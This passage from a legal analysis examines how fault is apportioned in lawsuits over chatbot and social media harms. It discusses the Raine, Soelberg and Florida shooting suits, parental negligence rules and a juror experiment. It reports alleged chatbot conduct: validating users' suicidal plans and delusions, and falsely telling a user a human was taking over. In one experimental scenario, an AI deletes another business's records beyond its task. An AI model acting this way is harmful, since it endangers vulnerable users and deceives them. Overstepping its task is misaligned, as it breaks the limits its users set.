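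*Scott* does not bind the San Francisco court, and *Tate* is a California case. The court could follow *Scott* on foreseeability or require the Raines to prove one of the traditional exceptions. Even if it follows *Scott*, the family will still have to address comparative fault.

### When the defendant's job is to prevent self-harm

*Cowan v. Doering* (1988) is the families' best argument for ignoring the user's fault altogether. A woman hospitalized in New Jersey after a suicide attempt harmed herself again and was badly injured. She sued the doctors and nurses, who wanted the jury to consider her own negligence. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that her act could not count against her because the staff had a duty to take reasonable care to prevent it.

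Patients who harm themselves because of poor supervision have, by definition, contributed to their injuries. Without this rule, a hospital could therefore seek reduced damages each time it failed to provide the supervision a patient needed, which would weaken the duty where it matters most.

The same court had already applied similar reasoning to a machine in *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing* (1972), where a young factory worker put his hand into a punch press that had no safety guard. The court would not let the manufacturer blame him for an accident that a guard would have prevented. New Jersey courts later justified this rule mainly on the ground that factory workers have little choice about the machines they use. California courts generally allow the user's fault to be compared with the manufacturer's under *Daly*, so the Raines would need to show that OpenAI had a protective duty like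 the hospital's.

Such duties usually depend on a special relationship, and California's highest court has been reluctant to extend them. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old man sued a church after his suicide because its pastors, who had counselled him, had not referred him to a psychiatrist. The court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no such duty. It worried that liability would discourage people from offering help, and noted that the pastors had no control over him. OpenAI has no more control over its users than the pastors had over him, and it can also argue that liability would discourage companies from offering chatbots that respond kindly to people in distress.

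The comparison is imperfect because a volunteer counsellor speaks to a few people and may have no training in recognising danger, whereas OpenAI runs a commercial product with a system for detecting self-harm. *Nally* also concerned a failure to refer someone to help, while the Raines allege that ChatGPT actively made matters worse. Someone who increases a danger ordinarily owes a duty of care even without a special relationship. That duty could make OpenAI liable, but the rule from *Cowan* does not clearly apply, because the duty covers every foreseeable danger rather than self-harm in particular.

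A company might also take on a protective duty by promising help. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died in 2025 after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT, allege that the chatbot displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human was there (McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025)). A person who believes help is coming may stop looking for it elsewhere. If the logs confirm the allegation, OpenAI would be in a worse position than the pastors, who made no such promise.

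### What detecting a crisis changes

The 1971 hospital decision suggests that knowing a particular person is at risk can create a duty to guard against that risk. If courts apply that idea to chatbots, OpenAI's evidence that ChatGPT referred Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times could weaken its defence. Something prompted those referrals, and the company will find it awkward to argue both that its product detected the danger and that his suicide was unforeseeable.

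An automated flag is weaker evidence than a nurse's observation. A novel, a song lyric or a remark about a friend may trigger it, and perhaps nobody at the company has read it. One flag should probably not make OpenAI responsible for a user's safety. Hundreds of flags on one account make a stronger case for responsibility, especially if the model continued to discuss the user's plans.

If the duty depends on detection, a company could avoid it by not looking. Courts can reduce this incentive by asking what a careful company would have detected, just as they ask whether a manufacturer should have known of a risk. They could also limit the duty to steps such as ending a dangerous line of conversation, showing crisis resources and sending the case to a trained reviewer, which would demand much less of a company than the constant supervision a hospital provides.

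With a duty that narrow, the argument from *Cowan* would apply if OpenAI had strong signs that a user was suicidal and ChatGPT kept helping with the plan. It would then make little sense to reduce the damages because the user carried it out. If the user concealed the danger, or if ChatGPT stopped and offered real help, the company may have met its duty, in which case the family would have no claim and there would be no damages to reduce.

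### Adult users

An adult cannot cancel the terms of use because of their age, and a jury will judge an adult by what a reasonable adult would have done. OpenAI can also argue that adults are entitled to private conversations about dark subjects, and that most would resent a chatbot that treated each one as an emergency. Those are good reasons for a narrower duty to intervene.

A user's being an adult is not a good reason to reject the argument from *Cowan*. The patient in that case was an adult, and so were three of the four people in *Scott*. The reasoning depends on what the defendant knew and was supposed to prevent. Shamblin's parents make this kind of claim when they allege that OpenAI accumulated extensive information about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT continued to validate them.

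Courts generally hold a person with a mental illness who injures someone else to the ordinary adult standard of care. When that person is the claimant, many courts are more lenient in comparing fault and ask how much care he or she was capable of taking. Under the lenient approach, if a man believed that ChatGPT had revealed a conspiracy and kept using the app, a jury would have to consider whether his delusion made closing it seem dangerous.

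The chatbot's effect on the illness matters too. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened the delusions he shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). If ChatGPT deepened a delusion, the company helped cause the incapacity that it would be asking the jury to overlook. The traditional exception for suicide similarly applies when the defendant caused the mental condition behind the act.

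Bipolar disorder can cause delusions without any chatbot, so expert witnesses would have to separate the effects of the illness from those of ChatGPT. Messages from before and after a change in the model, or from periods when the man stopped using ChatGPT, might help, though the result may still be uncertain.

### The Soelberg suits

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His family alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him and told him she had tried to kill him. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court, where its suit is now one of the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court about three weeks later.

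Fault is a simpler question for Adams's estate, because she was not using ChatGPT and nobody appears to accuse her of carelessness. OpenAI would have to argue that her son's crime was a superseding cause or a reason to assign him most of the responsibility. A crime does not usually break the chain of causation if the risk of that kind of crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Much therefore depends on whether OpenAI should have foreseen that agreeing with a paranoid user might endanger the person he feared.

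Soelberg's estate has to explain both his death and Adams's. OpenAI can cite his own acts, his struggles with alcohol and the delusions he brought to the conversation. It may also argue that a claimant should not profit from a serious crime, an argument some states treat as a complete defence. The estate answers that ChatGPT led him to believe he was defending himself. A jury could accept this and still think Adams's estate deserves the money more.

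Judge Seeborg relied on the difference between the two deaths when he refused to pause the federal case in April 2026. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. The Daily Journal reports that he also thought the warning claims might differ, because OpenAI may have known more about one risk than the other. A company that has studied suicide among its users for years may have much less evidence about users' violence towards their relatives.

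### Shootings and the duty to warn

Vandana Joshi is suing both OpenAI and Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband, Tiru Chabba, and one other person. State authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given Ikner information relevant to the attack, according to PBS. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In her complaint, quoted by CyberScoop, Joshi argues that Ikner's questions taken together gave reason to fear that he was planning to cause harm, possibly at that university.

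In September 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In reply to a further defence, Joshi argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

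American law seldom requires anyone to warn strangers about another person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires a psychotherapist to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Therapists have training, a continuing relationship with the patient and, usually, an identifiable victim to protect. Soelberg's fears allegedly centred on Adams, so she would have been easier to identify as a potential victim than Chabba, whom nobody could have picked out from the gunman's questions.

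But a duty to warn the police is different from a duty to design a chatbot that does not help with an attack. OpenAI could defeat the claim that it should have warned the police and still be liable for what ChatGPT wrote. Its argument that it could not have known of the plan is relevant to both duties, since information about a campus or a gun may be harmless in most conversations. Joshi's claim is strongest if the questions look alarming when read in order, even though each might seem harmless by itself.

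A closer case against OpenAI concerns the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. In a motion that became public in largely unredacted form on 7 December, OpenAI denied having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". It also said that ChatGPT had refused her over 1,800 times and suggested that she seek professional help over 500 times (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)).

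OpenAI knew more about her than it admits knowing about the Florida gunman. It banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and its staff discussed calling the police but decided not to, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). She later used ChatGPT again. OpenAI's best argument on causation is that she complained about its newer models in the autumn and said she would switch to another company's AI, after which her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 per cent. That argument is weaker against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police in June.

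The potential victim may also warn the company. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. If she can prove the earlier warnings, OpenAI could not claim, as it did in Florida, that it had no way of knowing about the danger.

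## Does a parent's failure to supervise reduce what the family recovers?

If a jury decided that Adam Raine's parents should have noticed what was happening to him, the effect on damages would depend on whose claim it was considering. A parent's carelessness can reduce what that parent recovers for their own loss. It does not count as the child's carelessness, so it does not directly reduce what the child, or a dead child's estate, recovers. But in many states, including California, a company can get much the same result by asking the jury to assign the parent a share of the fault.

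### Whose carelessness counts in which claim

American courts once treated a parent's carelessness as the child's own, a rule called imputed negligence. In *Hartfield v. Roper* (1839), a sleigh ran over a two-year-old boy whose parents had let him wander into the road. The New York court reasoned that a toddler cannot look after himself, so his parents had to exercise care on his behalf. At that time, any fault by a claimant defeated the whole claim, so the boy recovered nothing.

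New York's legislature abolished the rule in 1935, and the other states that had followed it gradually gave it up. Under the modern rule, in section 488 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a parent's negligence does not prevent an injured child from recovering.

The survival action in *Raine* follows the modern rule because the claim was originally Adam's. The usual view is that the company's debt was to Adam, so the amount doesn't depend on who his heirs are. This holds even though his parents would probably inherit any money recovered, and so may seem to escape the consequences of their own carelessness.

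In the wrongful death action, the parents seek compensation for their own losses, mainly their son's companionship, and a jury can reduce that sum for their own fault. If the jury blamed only one parent, it would not attribute that parent's fault to the other.

| Claim | Whose loss? | Direct effect of a parent's carelessness | Can the company still ask for a parent's share in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
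| A living child's own claim | The child's | None | Yes |
| The estate's survival action | The dead child's | None | Yes |
| The parents' wrongful death action | The parents' | Reduces the careless parent's recovery | Yes, against the other parent's claim |

### May a child sue a parent?

If a company wants a parent to pay part of a child's damages, it usually has to show that the parent is liable to the child. For much of the twentieth century this was impossible in most states, because a child could not sue a parent for negligence. Courts traced this parental immunity to *Hewlett v. George* (1891), in which Mississippi's highest court refused to let a daughter sue her mother for having her confined in an asylum. The court feared such suits would destroy the peace of families.

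Wisconsin's Supreme Court abolished most parental immunity in *Goller v. White* (1963). A foster father had let a 12-year-old boy ride on a tractor's drawbar, where a protruding bolt injured him. The court let the boy sue but kept the immunity for exercises of parental authority and for ordinary decisions about food, housing, medical treatment and "other care". Deciding how long a teenager may use a phone looks like an exercise of parental authority, so a Wisconsin parent might still be immune for that decision.

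California went further in *Gibson v. Gibson* (1971). A father towing a jeep at night stopped on the highway and told his son to get out and adjust its wheels, and another vehicle hit the boy. The state's supreme court abolished parental immunity and rejected Wisconsin's two exceptions, because it thought they would leave parents free to be careless in those areas. A California jury considers what a reasonable and prudent parent would have done in the same situation. The court recognised that parents must be able to discipline their children and make choices for them, and expected juries to take this into account.

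New York had also abolished the general immunity by 1974, when its highest court decided *Holodook v. Spencer*. A driver had hit a four-year-old who ran out from between parked cars. The driver tried to make the child's mother share the cost, arguing that she had supervised him badly. The court held that a child has no claim against a parent for poor supervision, so the driver had no right to contribution from her.

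The court observed that almost any childhood accident could lead to an accusation of poor supervision, and that parents differ widely in how much freedom they give their children. It also worried that parents would hesitate to sue for an injured child if the defendant could sue them in return. Families often share money, so a payment by the mother might in practice come out of the child's compensation.

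### Making the parents contribute

Contribution is a defendant's right to recover part of the damages from someone else who was at fault. California courts often call the comparable remedy equitable indemnity. The main California case on it is *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978). Glen Gregos, a teenager, lost the use of his legs after an accident in a cross-country motorcycle race for novices, and he sued the association that had helped organise it. The association replied that his parents had known the risks, supervised him badly and encouraged him to take part. The Supreme Court of California let the association bring a claim against them for their share of the damages.

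OpenAI could try the same claim against the parents in a suit by a living child. But parents whose child began using ChatGPT for geometry would be harder to blame than the Gregos parents, who were allegedly involved in their son's decision to enter an obviously dangerous race. Even a successful claim could be worth little, because many household insurance policies exclude injuries to relatives who live in the home.

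New York allows contribution in some cases despite *Holodook*. In *Nolechek v. Gesuale* (1978), a father had given a motorcycle to his 16-year-old son, who was blind in one eye and had poor sight in the other. The boy died when he rode into a cable across a private road. New York's highest court let the defendants seek contribution from the father because parents owe others a duty not to give a child a dangerous instrument that he cannot use safely. This argument would be awkward for a chatbot company because it would have to describe its own product as a dangerous instrument.

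### A share for someone who is not a defendant

Where the rules on non-party fault allow it, a company can ask jurors to assign a percentage of fault to everyone who contributed to the injury, including parents whom no one has sued. If the law then makes the company pay only its own percentage, the parents' share reduces what the child recovers.

Florida's leading case on non-party fault is *Fabre v. Marin* (1993). Ann Marin was hurt while her husband was driving, and the jury put half the fault on him and half on another driver. Florida law prevented her from suing her husband, but the state's Supreme Court held that the other driver should pay only half of the damages for pain and similar losses. In *Y.H. Investments v. Godales* (1997), the court applied the same reasoning to a parent whom an injured child could not have sued. Character Technologies could therefore have tried to prove at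 trial that Megan Garcia was partly to blame, even if Florida's remaining parental immunity would have protected her from a suit by her son.

In 1986, California voters adopted a similar rule for noneconomic damages, which cover losses such as pain, grief and lost companionship. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), a 15-year-old farm worker whose hand was caught in a grape harvester sued the manufacturer. The jury also found his employer at fault, but workers' compensation law barred him from suing it. The Supreme Court of California held that the rule still applied, so the manufacturer did not have to pay the employer's share of the noneconomic damages. A company at fault can still have to pay economic damages, such as medical costs and lost earnings, in full.

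A California appeals court applied this rule to parents in *Doe v. Coronado Unified School District* (2026). A former student had won damages from the district for negligence, but the trial judge had left her parents off the list of people to whom jurors could assign fault. The appeals court upheld the negligence finding and the award amount, but held that leaving out the parents was an error and sent the case back for a limited retrial.

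This decision gives OpenAI a good reason to ask for a line for the parents on the verdict form in any case about a child. OpenAI would still have to prove that the parents were careless. A parent who received an alert in 2026 and did nothing for a week would be much easier to blame than Adam's parents, who had no alerts. A parent who never linked an account would fall between the two, and a jury would probably want to know whether OpenAI had told that parent why linking mattered.

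New York's rule in *Holodook* probably also bars courts from reducing the family's recovery because a parent failed to supervise the child. If poor supervision is not a wrong against the child, the jury has no parental fault to count.

### What jurors heard about K.G.M.'s mother

K.G.M.'s suit against Meta and YouTube is the best evidence so far of how a parent's conduct comes up in a trial about an online product. She was suing for her own injuries, so jurors could not treat her mother's conduct as hers. Daily Journal's *Judge lets social media firms keep key defenses in youth suits* (2025) reported that Judge Carolyn Kuhl had refused to strike several defences in the coordinated cases, which left the companies free to argue about apportioning fault.

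K.G.M., who was 20 when the trial ended in March 2026, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The companies focused on her life before then. According to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), they described verbal and physical abuse by her mother and her father's departure when she was three. They also alleged that she had been exposed to domestic violence, which she denied witnessing. Citing medical records and testimony from people who had treated her, they argued that social media had come up only to a limited extent in her treatment and that nobody had diagnosed her with an addiction.

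K.G.M.'s lawyers tried to keep some of the evidence about her family from the jury. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser’s History* reported that they called it irrelevant and likely to prejudice jurors against her, while Meta said it was relevant to the central question of what had harmed her mental health. Meta's lawyer Phyllis Jones played videos K.G.M. had recorded of her mother yelling at her. Jones also referred her nearly 20 times to the transcript of her earlier testimony, which contradicted some of her answers, according to Fortune (2026).

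K.G.M. defended her mother. She said that one post about the shouting was "dramaticized by me to get attention" and that most of the arguments in the recordings were over chores, Courthouse News reported. She told the court that her mother "wasn't perfect, but she was trying her best", and that she would not now call her mother's conduct abuse or neglect, according to CBS News. But under cross-examination she agreed that her mother had been physically and emotionally abusive when K.G.M. was in about the sixth grade and harming herself, KSL NewsRadio reported.

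Both sides relied on her troubled home. Her lawyers argued that it had made her vulnerable and that the companies preyed on her. The companies argued that she had used their apps to cope with existing problems. Neither argument requires a jury to decide whether her mother supervised her phone use properly.

A mother's abuse may injure a child even if an app played no part, and a company should not have to pay for that injury. Accusing the mother of poor supervision means accepting that the app caused harm but arguing that she should have prevented it. The companies focused on the first argument, which could win them the case outright if jurors decided that their products had not been a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s condition.

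Google's lawyer came closer to a supervision argument when the jurors were considering punitive damages. He pointed to YouTube Kids, parental controls and "quiet hours", conceded that these tools were not perfect, and said that users ultimately control how they use their devices. K.G.M.'s lawyer called the tools "band-aids". The jurors took about 40 minutes to decide on punitive damages against both companies.

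### The verdict and the appeal

The jurors took nine days to decide on the $3 million in compensation and the 70–30 split between Meta and YouTube, and they voted nine to three on both, according to Daily Journal. They then added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, for a total of $6 million.

The *Verdict Form* had no line for K.G.M. or her mother, so a juror who thought the mother was 40 per cent responsible still had to divide 100 per cent between the companies. The 70 and 30 per cent shares therefore don't measure either company's responsibility relative to the mother's.

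Putting the mother on the verdict form might have reduced what the companies owed, but it would have been risky. To have jurors assign her a share of responsibility for poor supervision, the companies would have had to argue that a careful mother would have protected her daughter from their apps. That conflicts with their main argument that the apps had done little harm. It would also have invited jurors to compare what one parent knew about the apps with what Meta and Google knew.

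On 9 June, Kuhl denied the companies a new trial and rejected their argument that Section 230 protected them (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). She also found ample evidence for the verdict and the punitive damages, and rejected their First Amendment defence (MLex, *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict*, 2026). By July, both companies were challenging the verdict (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026).

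*Doe v. Coronado Unified School District* might help them if they asked Kuhl to list the mother and Kuhl refused. If they never asked, an appeal court would normally not let them raise the issue now. Even if they won on this point, the court might order only a new division of the noneconomic damages, since the appeal court in *Doe* left the finding of negligence in place.

### The later social media cases of 2026

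None of the next cases in Los Angeles had produced a verdict by early December, so they had not shown whether jurors would assign a share of responsibility to a parent. In April, Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of other possible causes of the plaintiffs' problems, including sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). R.K.C., a minor from Florida whose case was due to be tried second, then settled with Google, TikTok and Snap. He dropped his claims against Meta days before jury selection, and Meta said it had paid him nothing, Daily Journal reported.

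In October the court began choosing jurors for a case against Meta and Snap that involved two teenagers. One of them, K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, alleged that Instagram and Snapchat had contributed to her depression and self-harm. She contended in her complaint that neither children nor their parents fully understood the apps' addictive features. Meta replied that "her personal circumstances were a substantial factor in her struggles" and that she had used TikTok far more, according to ABC News' *Jury selection set to begin in Los Angeles* (2026). Meta settled on 30 October and Snap settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November, ending the trial, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

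These outcomes do not show that evidence about families makes plaintiffs give up, because the settlements are confidential and R.K.C. may have had other reasons to drop his claims against Meta. But a family considering a suit against a chatbot company can expect to face similar evidence. Chat logs may make that evidence more painful, since a teenager may have written to the chatbot about every argument at home, and the parents may first read those messages while preparing for trial.

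### Should a parent's share count?

IBTimes UK's *Internet Divided Over Meta-Google Verdict for Teen Depression* reported that after the K.G.M. verdict, many people online asked why the companies should pay for bad parenting. Their complaint has a serious argument behind it. If a father ignores three accurate alerts about his daughter and she is then injured, he is responsible for part of the loss. A rule that keeps his conduct from the jury makes the company pay for his lapse as well as its own. The rule also gives the company less reason to build good alerts, because alerts that parents ignored would not reduce its liability.

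The father's share comes out of his daughter's compensation, although she did not choose him or ignore the alerts. Unless she sues him, no one will pay her that money. This can come close to imputed negligence, which American law abandoned because it punished children for what their parents had done. Children with the least attentive parents would recover the smallest part of their losses, even though these children most need a product to be safe without supervision.

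Parents already have a far stronger reason to protect a child than the fear of a smaller damages award, so reducing the award is unlikely to make them much more careful. But it may discourage them from suing, because bereaved parents would risk a public finding that they were, for example, 25 per cent responsible for their child's death. If enough of them decided not to sue, a developer might never have to defend a dangerous design in court. The New York court worried about this in *Holodook*, though nobody seems to have measured how often this fear stops parents from suing.

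Parents left off the verdict form could still be blamed at trial. K.G.M.'s mother was not on the form, but jurors still watched videos of her screaming at her daughter because her conduct was relevant to causation. A judge could protect families further by limiting such evidence to conduct that might have caused the injury and excluding general attacks on a parent's character.

For chatbots, it is probably fairest to base a parent's share of responsibility on what the parent actually knew. There is a reasonable case for assigning a share to a parent who ignored a clear, timely alert, because that parent had the information and the chance to act, unlike one who merely failed to suspect a homework aid. California's reasonable-parent test is flexible enough to produce this result, but jurors will apply it already knowing how the conversations ended.

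## How do shares of fault become sums of money?

Suppose a teenager is badly injured in a suicide attempt after months of conversation with a chatbot and sues its developer. The jury sets the damages at $10 million, with $2 million for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, and $8 million for non-economic losses such as pain and distress. It finds the developer 60 per cent at fault, the teenager 15 per cent and a parent 25 per cent. The developer could owe the teenager $8.5 million, $6.5 million, $6 million or nothing, depending on the state.

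### One verdict under four rules

Most states follow comparative fault, which reduces the teenager's damages by 15 per cent, their share of the fault, to $8.5 million. These states differ over how much of that sum the teenager may collect from the developer alone.

- Several liability. The developer pays only its own percentage, which is 60 per cent of $10 million, or $6 million. The teenager has to recover the other $2.5 million from the parent, if the law allows it and the parent has the money.
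- Joint and several liability. The teenager may collect the whole $8.5 million from the developer. The developer can then ask the parent for $2.5 million in states that allow such a claim, but it bears the loss if the parent cannot pay.
- California's split rule. Liability is joint for economic damages but "several only" for non-economic damages, in the words of Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1431.2*. The developer owes $1.7 million for the economic losses ($2 million less the teenager's 15 per cent) and $4.8 million for the others (60 per cent of $8 million), a total of $6.5 million.
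- Contributory negligence. In the few places that keep this older rule, such as Maryland, any fault by the teenager defeats the claim. The developer owes nothing, although it was four times as much at fault.

The Supreme Court of California explained in the grape harvester case that the state used joint and several liability for both kinds of loss until voters adopted the split rule in 1986 as Proposition 51. In their findings, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1431.1*, the voters called the earlier approach "the deep pocket rule" and complained that claimants sued wealthy defendants who had done little or nothing wrong.

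Under the split rule, how a court classifies each loss affects how much the developer owes. Only "objectively verifiable monetary losses" count as economic, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. If the teenager needed lifelong nursing care and the jury swapped the economic and noneconomic amounts, the developer would owe $6.8 million for economic losses and $1.2 million for noneconomic ones. That is $1.5 million more, even though the total damages and the shares of fault are the same. A teenager whose injuries are mainly psychological therefore has a strong reason to document the cost of future treatment.

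A settlement can also change the sum. In *Rashidi v. Moser*, economic damages made up 8.62 per cent of a patient's $1.45 million award, and another company had already settled with him for $2 million. According to the Supreme Court of California, the appeal court treated the same percentage of the settlement, $172,400, as payment for economic losses, which cancelled the $125,000 in economic damages. If the parent in the invented case had settled for $1 million before trial, a court using this formula would treat 20 per cent of the settlement as economic and reduce the developer's bill by only $200,000.

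### When the teenager's share is larger, or zero

Now suppose the jury finds the teenager 55 per cent at fault, the developer 30 per cent and the parent 15 per cent. California allows claimants to recover however large their own share of fault, so the developer would still owe $3.3 million. Many other states deny recovery once a claimant's fault reaches a threshold. A 50 per cent bar excludes claimants who are half or more to blame, and a 51 per cent bar excludes only those who are more than half to blame. This teenager would recover nothing under either bar.

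The two bars give different results when the teenager's share is exactly 50 per cent. If the developer's share were 35 per cent and liability were several, it would owe $3.5 million under the 51 per cent bar and nothing under the 50 per cent bar. Under the 50 per cent bar, the developer could owe millions if jurors put the teenager's share at 49 per cent instead, though they could hardly explain why a teenager was 50 rather than 49 per cent to blame for staying in a conversation.

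If the injured child were four, many states would not let the jury assign the child any fault. The jury would divide all the fault between the developer and the parent, perhaps 70 to 30. Contributory negligence would no longer defeat the claim, and the amount the developer owed would depend on the state's rule for sharing liability among wrongdoers.

| What the developer owes | Teenager 15%, developer 60%, parent 25% | Teenager 55%, developer 30%, parent 15% | Young child 0%, developer 70%, parent 30% |
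|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $6 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| Several liability with a 50% or 51% bar | $6 million | Nothing | $7 million |
| Joint and several liability | $8.5 million | $4.5 million | $10 million |
| California's split rule | $6.5 million | $3.3 million | $7.6 million |
| Contributory negligence | Nothing | Nothing | $7 million or $10 million |

All these figures assume that jurors may assign the parent a share, which they probably could not do in New York.

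### Do jurors blame the chatbot itself?

A chatbot cannot be a defendant or pay damages, so no verdict form gives it a percentage of fault. Some jurors may still think it deserves one. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that blame goes when the law does not allow people to assign it to the chatbot. They preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data. Their 199 participants were people in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

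Participants first learned a simplified legal test. Someone is at fault if they failed to take reasonable care, if the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and if harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases, all with a loss of $100,000:

- Fake kidnapping. A fan cloned an influencer's voice with an AI tool and other software, and shared the recordings online. A scammer played one of them to her husband, who paid a ransom without calling her.
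- Weight-loss plan. A man gave a friend an AI system's diet plan and suggested that he also fast. The friend had a kidney condition, ignored the plan's advice to see a doctor, and ended up in hospital after fasting.
- Leaked manuscript. An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, and the company that ran it used the novel as training data. Other users extracted passages and posted them, which cost the author a book deal.
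- Data loss. A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from the server they shared.

In each case the victim sued both the person who had used the AI and the company that had developed and deployed it. The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system.
2. The researchers told them that the AI system was not a legal person and could not be at fault. Participants then divided the fault among the other three.
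3. Participants learned how the law converts percentages into money and divided the fault once more, while a calculator on the screen showed what each defendant would owe.

In the first phase, 36 per cent of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. They did so most often in the manuscript and data cases, where the company had contributed to the harm. Assigning fault to the AI was only weakly related to how far participants thought AI systems in daily life could plan or feel. In their explanations, some participants treated the AI almost as an employee who should have asked before deleting files, while others said it could do only what the company allowed.

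### Where the AI's share went

Nguyen and colleagues used two measures to track the AI's share into the second phase. They illustrate the measures with three participants, P167, P099 and P033, who began with the same division of fault in the manuscript case but ended with different ones.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
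| If the company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If every other share grows in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| P167's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| P099's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| P033's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The absolute measure is the number of points that go to the victim or the user, on the assumption that the company should take all 15. P167 gave all 15 to the company, so the measure is zero. P099 gave the victim two more points and the user six, so the measure is eight.

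The proportional measure allows for people who scale up the remaining shares in proportion until they add up to 100. The victim, company and user began with 85 per cent of the fault between them, so their expected shares are their original shares divided by 0.85. P099's answer matches these after rounding, so by this measure no blame moved to the victim or user. P033 shifted blame by both measures, more than doubling the victim's share and reducing the company's, although the company was the only remaining party responsible for making the AI.

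A record is one participant's answers about one case. By the absolute measure, participants moved some of the AI's fault to the victim, the user or both in 71 (73 per cent) of the 97 records in which the AI had received some fault. By the proportional measure, they did so in 26 of 95 records (27 per cent). The second count leaves out two records in which the AI had received all the fault, because there were no other shares to enlarge.

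The 73 per cent figure is a concern only if the company should take the AI's whole share. Nguyen and colleagues do not commit to that view, but they give two arguments for it. The first is that an employer takes on the whole share of an employee who was acting for it. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer, and the court added the two together. The second is that strict liability makes a manufacturer answer for its defective product. Both arguments fit a developer that trains and runs its own chatbot, because neither the user nor the parent could have changed how the chatbot behaves in general.

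The 27 per cent figure is better evidence that people actively moved blame towards the victim or user. But every participant saw the AI removed from the list between the first two phases. Without a comparison group that answered twice with the AI still listed, it's hard to know how many people had simply reconsidered the case.

Even proportional enlargement can cost an injured person a lot of money. Suppose the jurors in the invented case wanted to assign 20 per cent of the fault to the chatbot, 40 to the developer, 15 to the teenager and 25 to the parent. If they add the chatbot's share to the developer's, the developer has 60 per cent and owes $6 million under several liability. If they instead enlarge the three remaining shares in proportion, the developer has 50 per cent and owes $5 million.

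The gap is wider in states such as Texas, where a defendant is jointly liable only if it bears more than half of the fault. There the developer would owe $8.5 million if it bore 60 per cent of the fault but $5 million if it bore 50 per cent. In a product case, a judge could reduce this risk by telling jurors to count the chatbot's defects as the developer's responsibility.

### Do jurors adjust their findings to reach a threshold?

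Nguyen and colleagues also predicted that jurors who knew about a threshold would adjust their fault percentages to help the victim. In the third phase, about two-thirds of participants learned a rule with a threshold: contributory negligence, a 50 per cent bar, joint and several liability, or joint liability only for a defendant with at least 51 per cent of the fault. The others learned comparative fault and several liability, under which a small change in fault changes the sum paid only slightly.

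Few participants crossed a threshold. Participants who had learned a threshold rule did so in 10 of 258 records, and the others did so in 3 of 131. No single rule had a statistically significant effect. When the researchers combined all four rules, knowing the rule made a finding on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

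Those who did cross a threshold in the victim's favour did not mention the money. One cut the victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent, so that the 50 per cent bar no longer blocked the claim, and otherwise repeated the earlier explanation. Another raised the company's share from 10 to 51 per cent by assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the case description.

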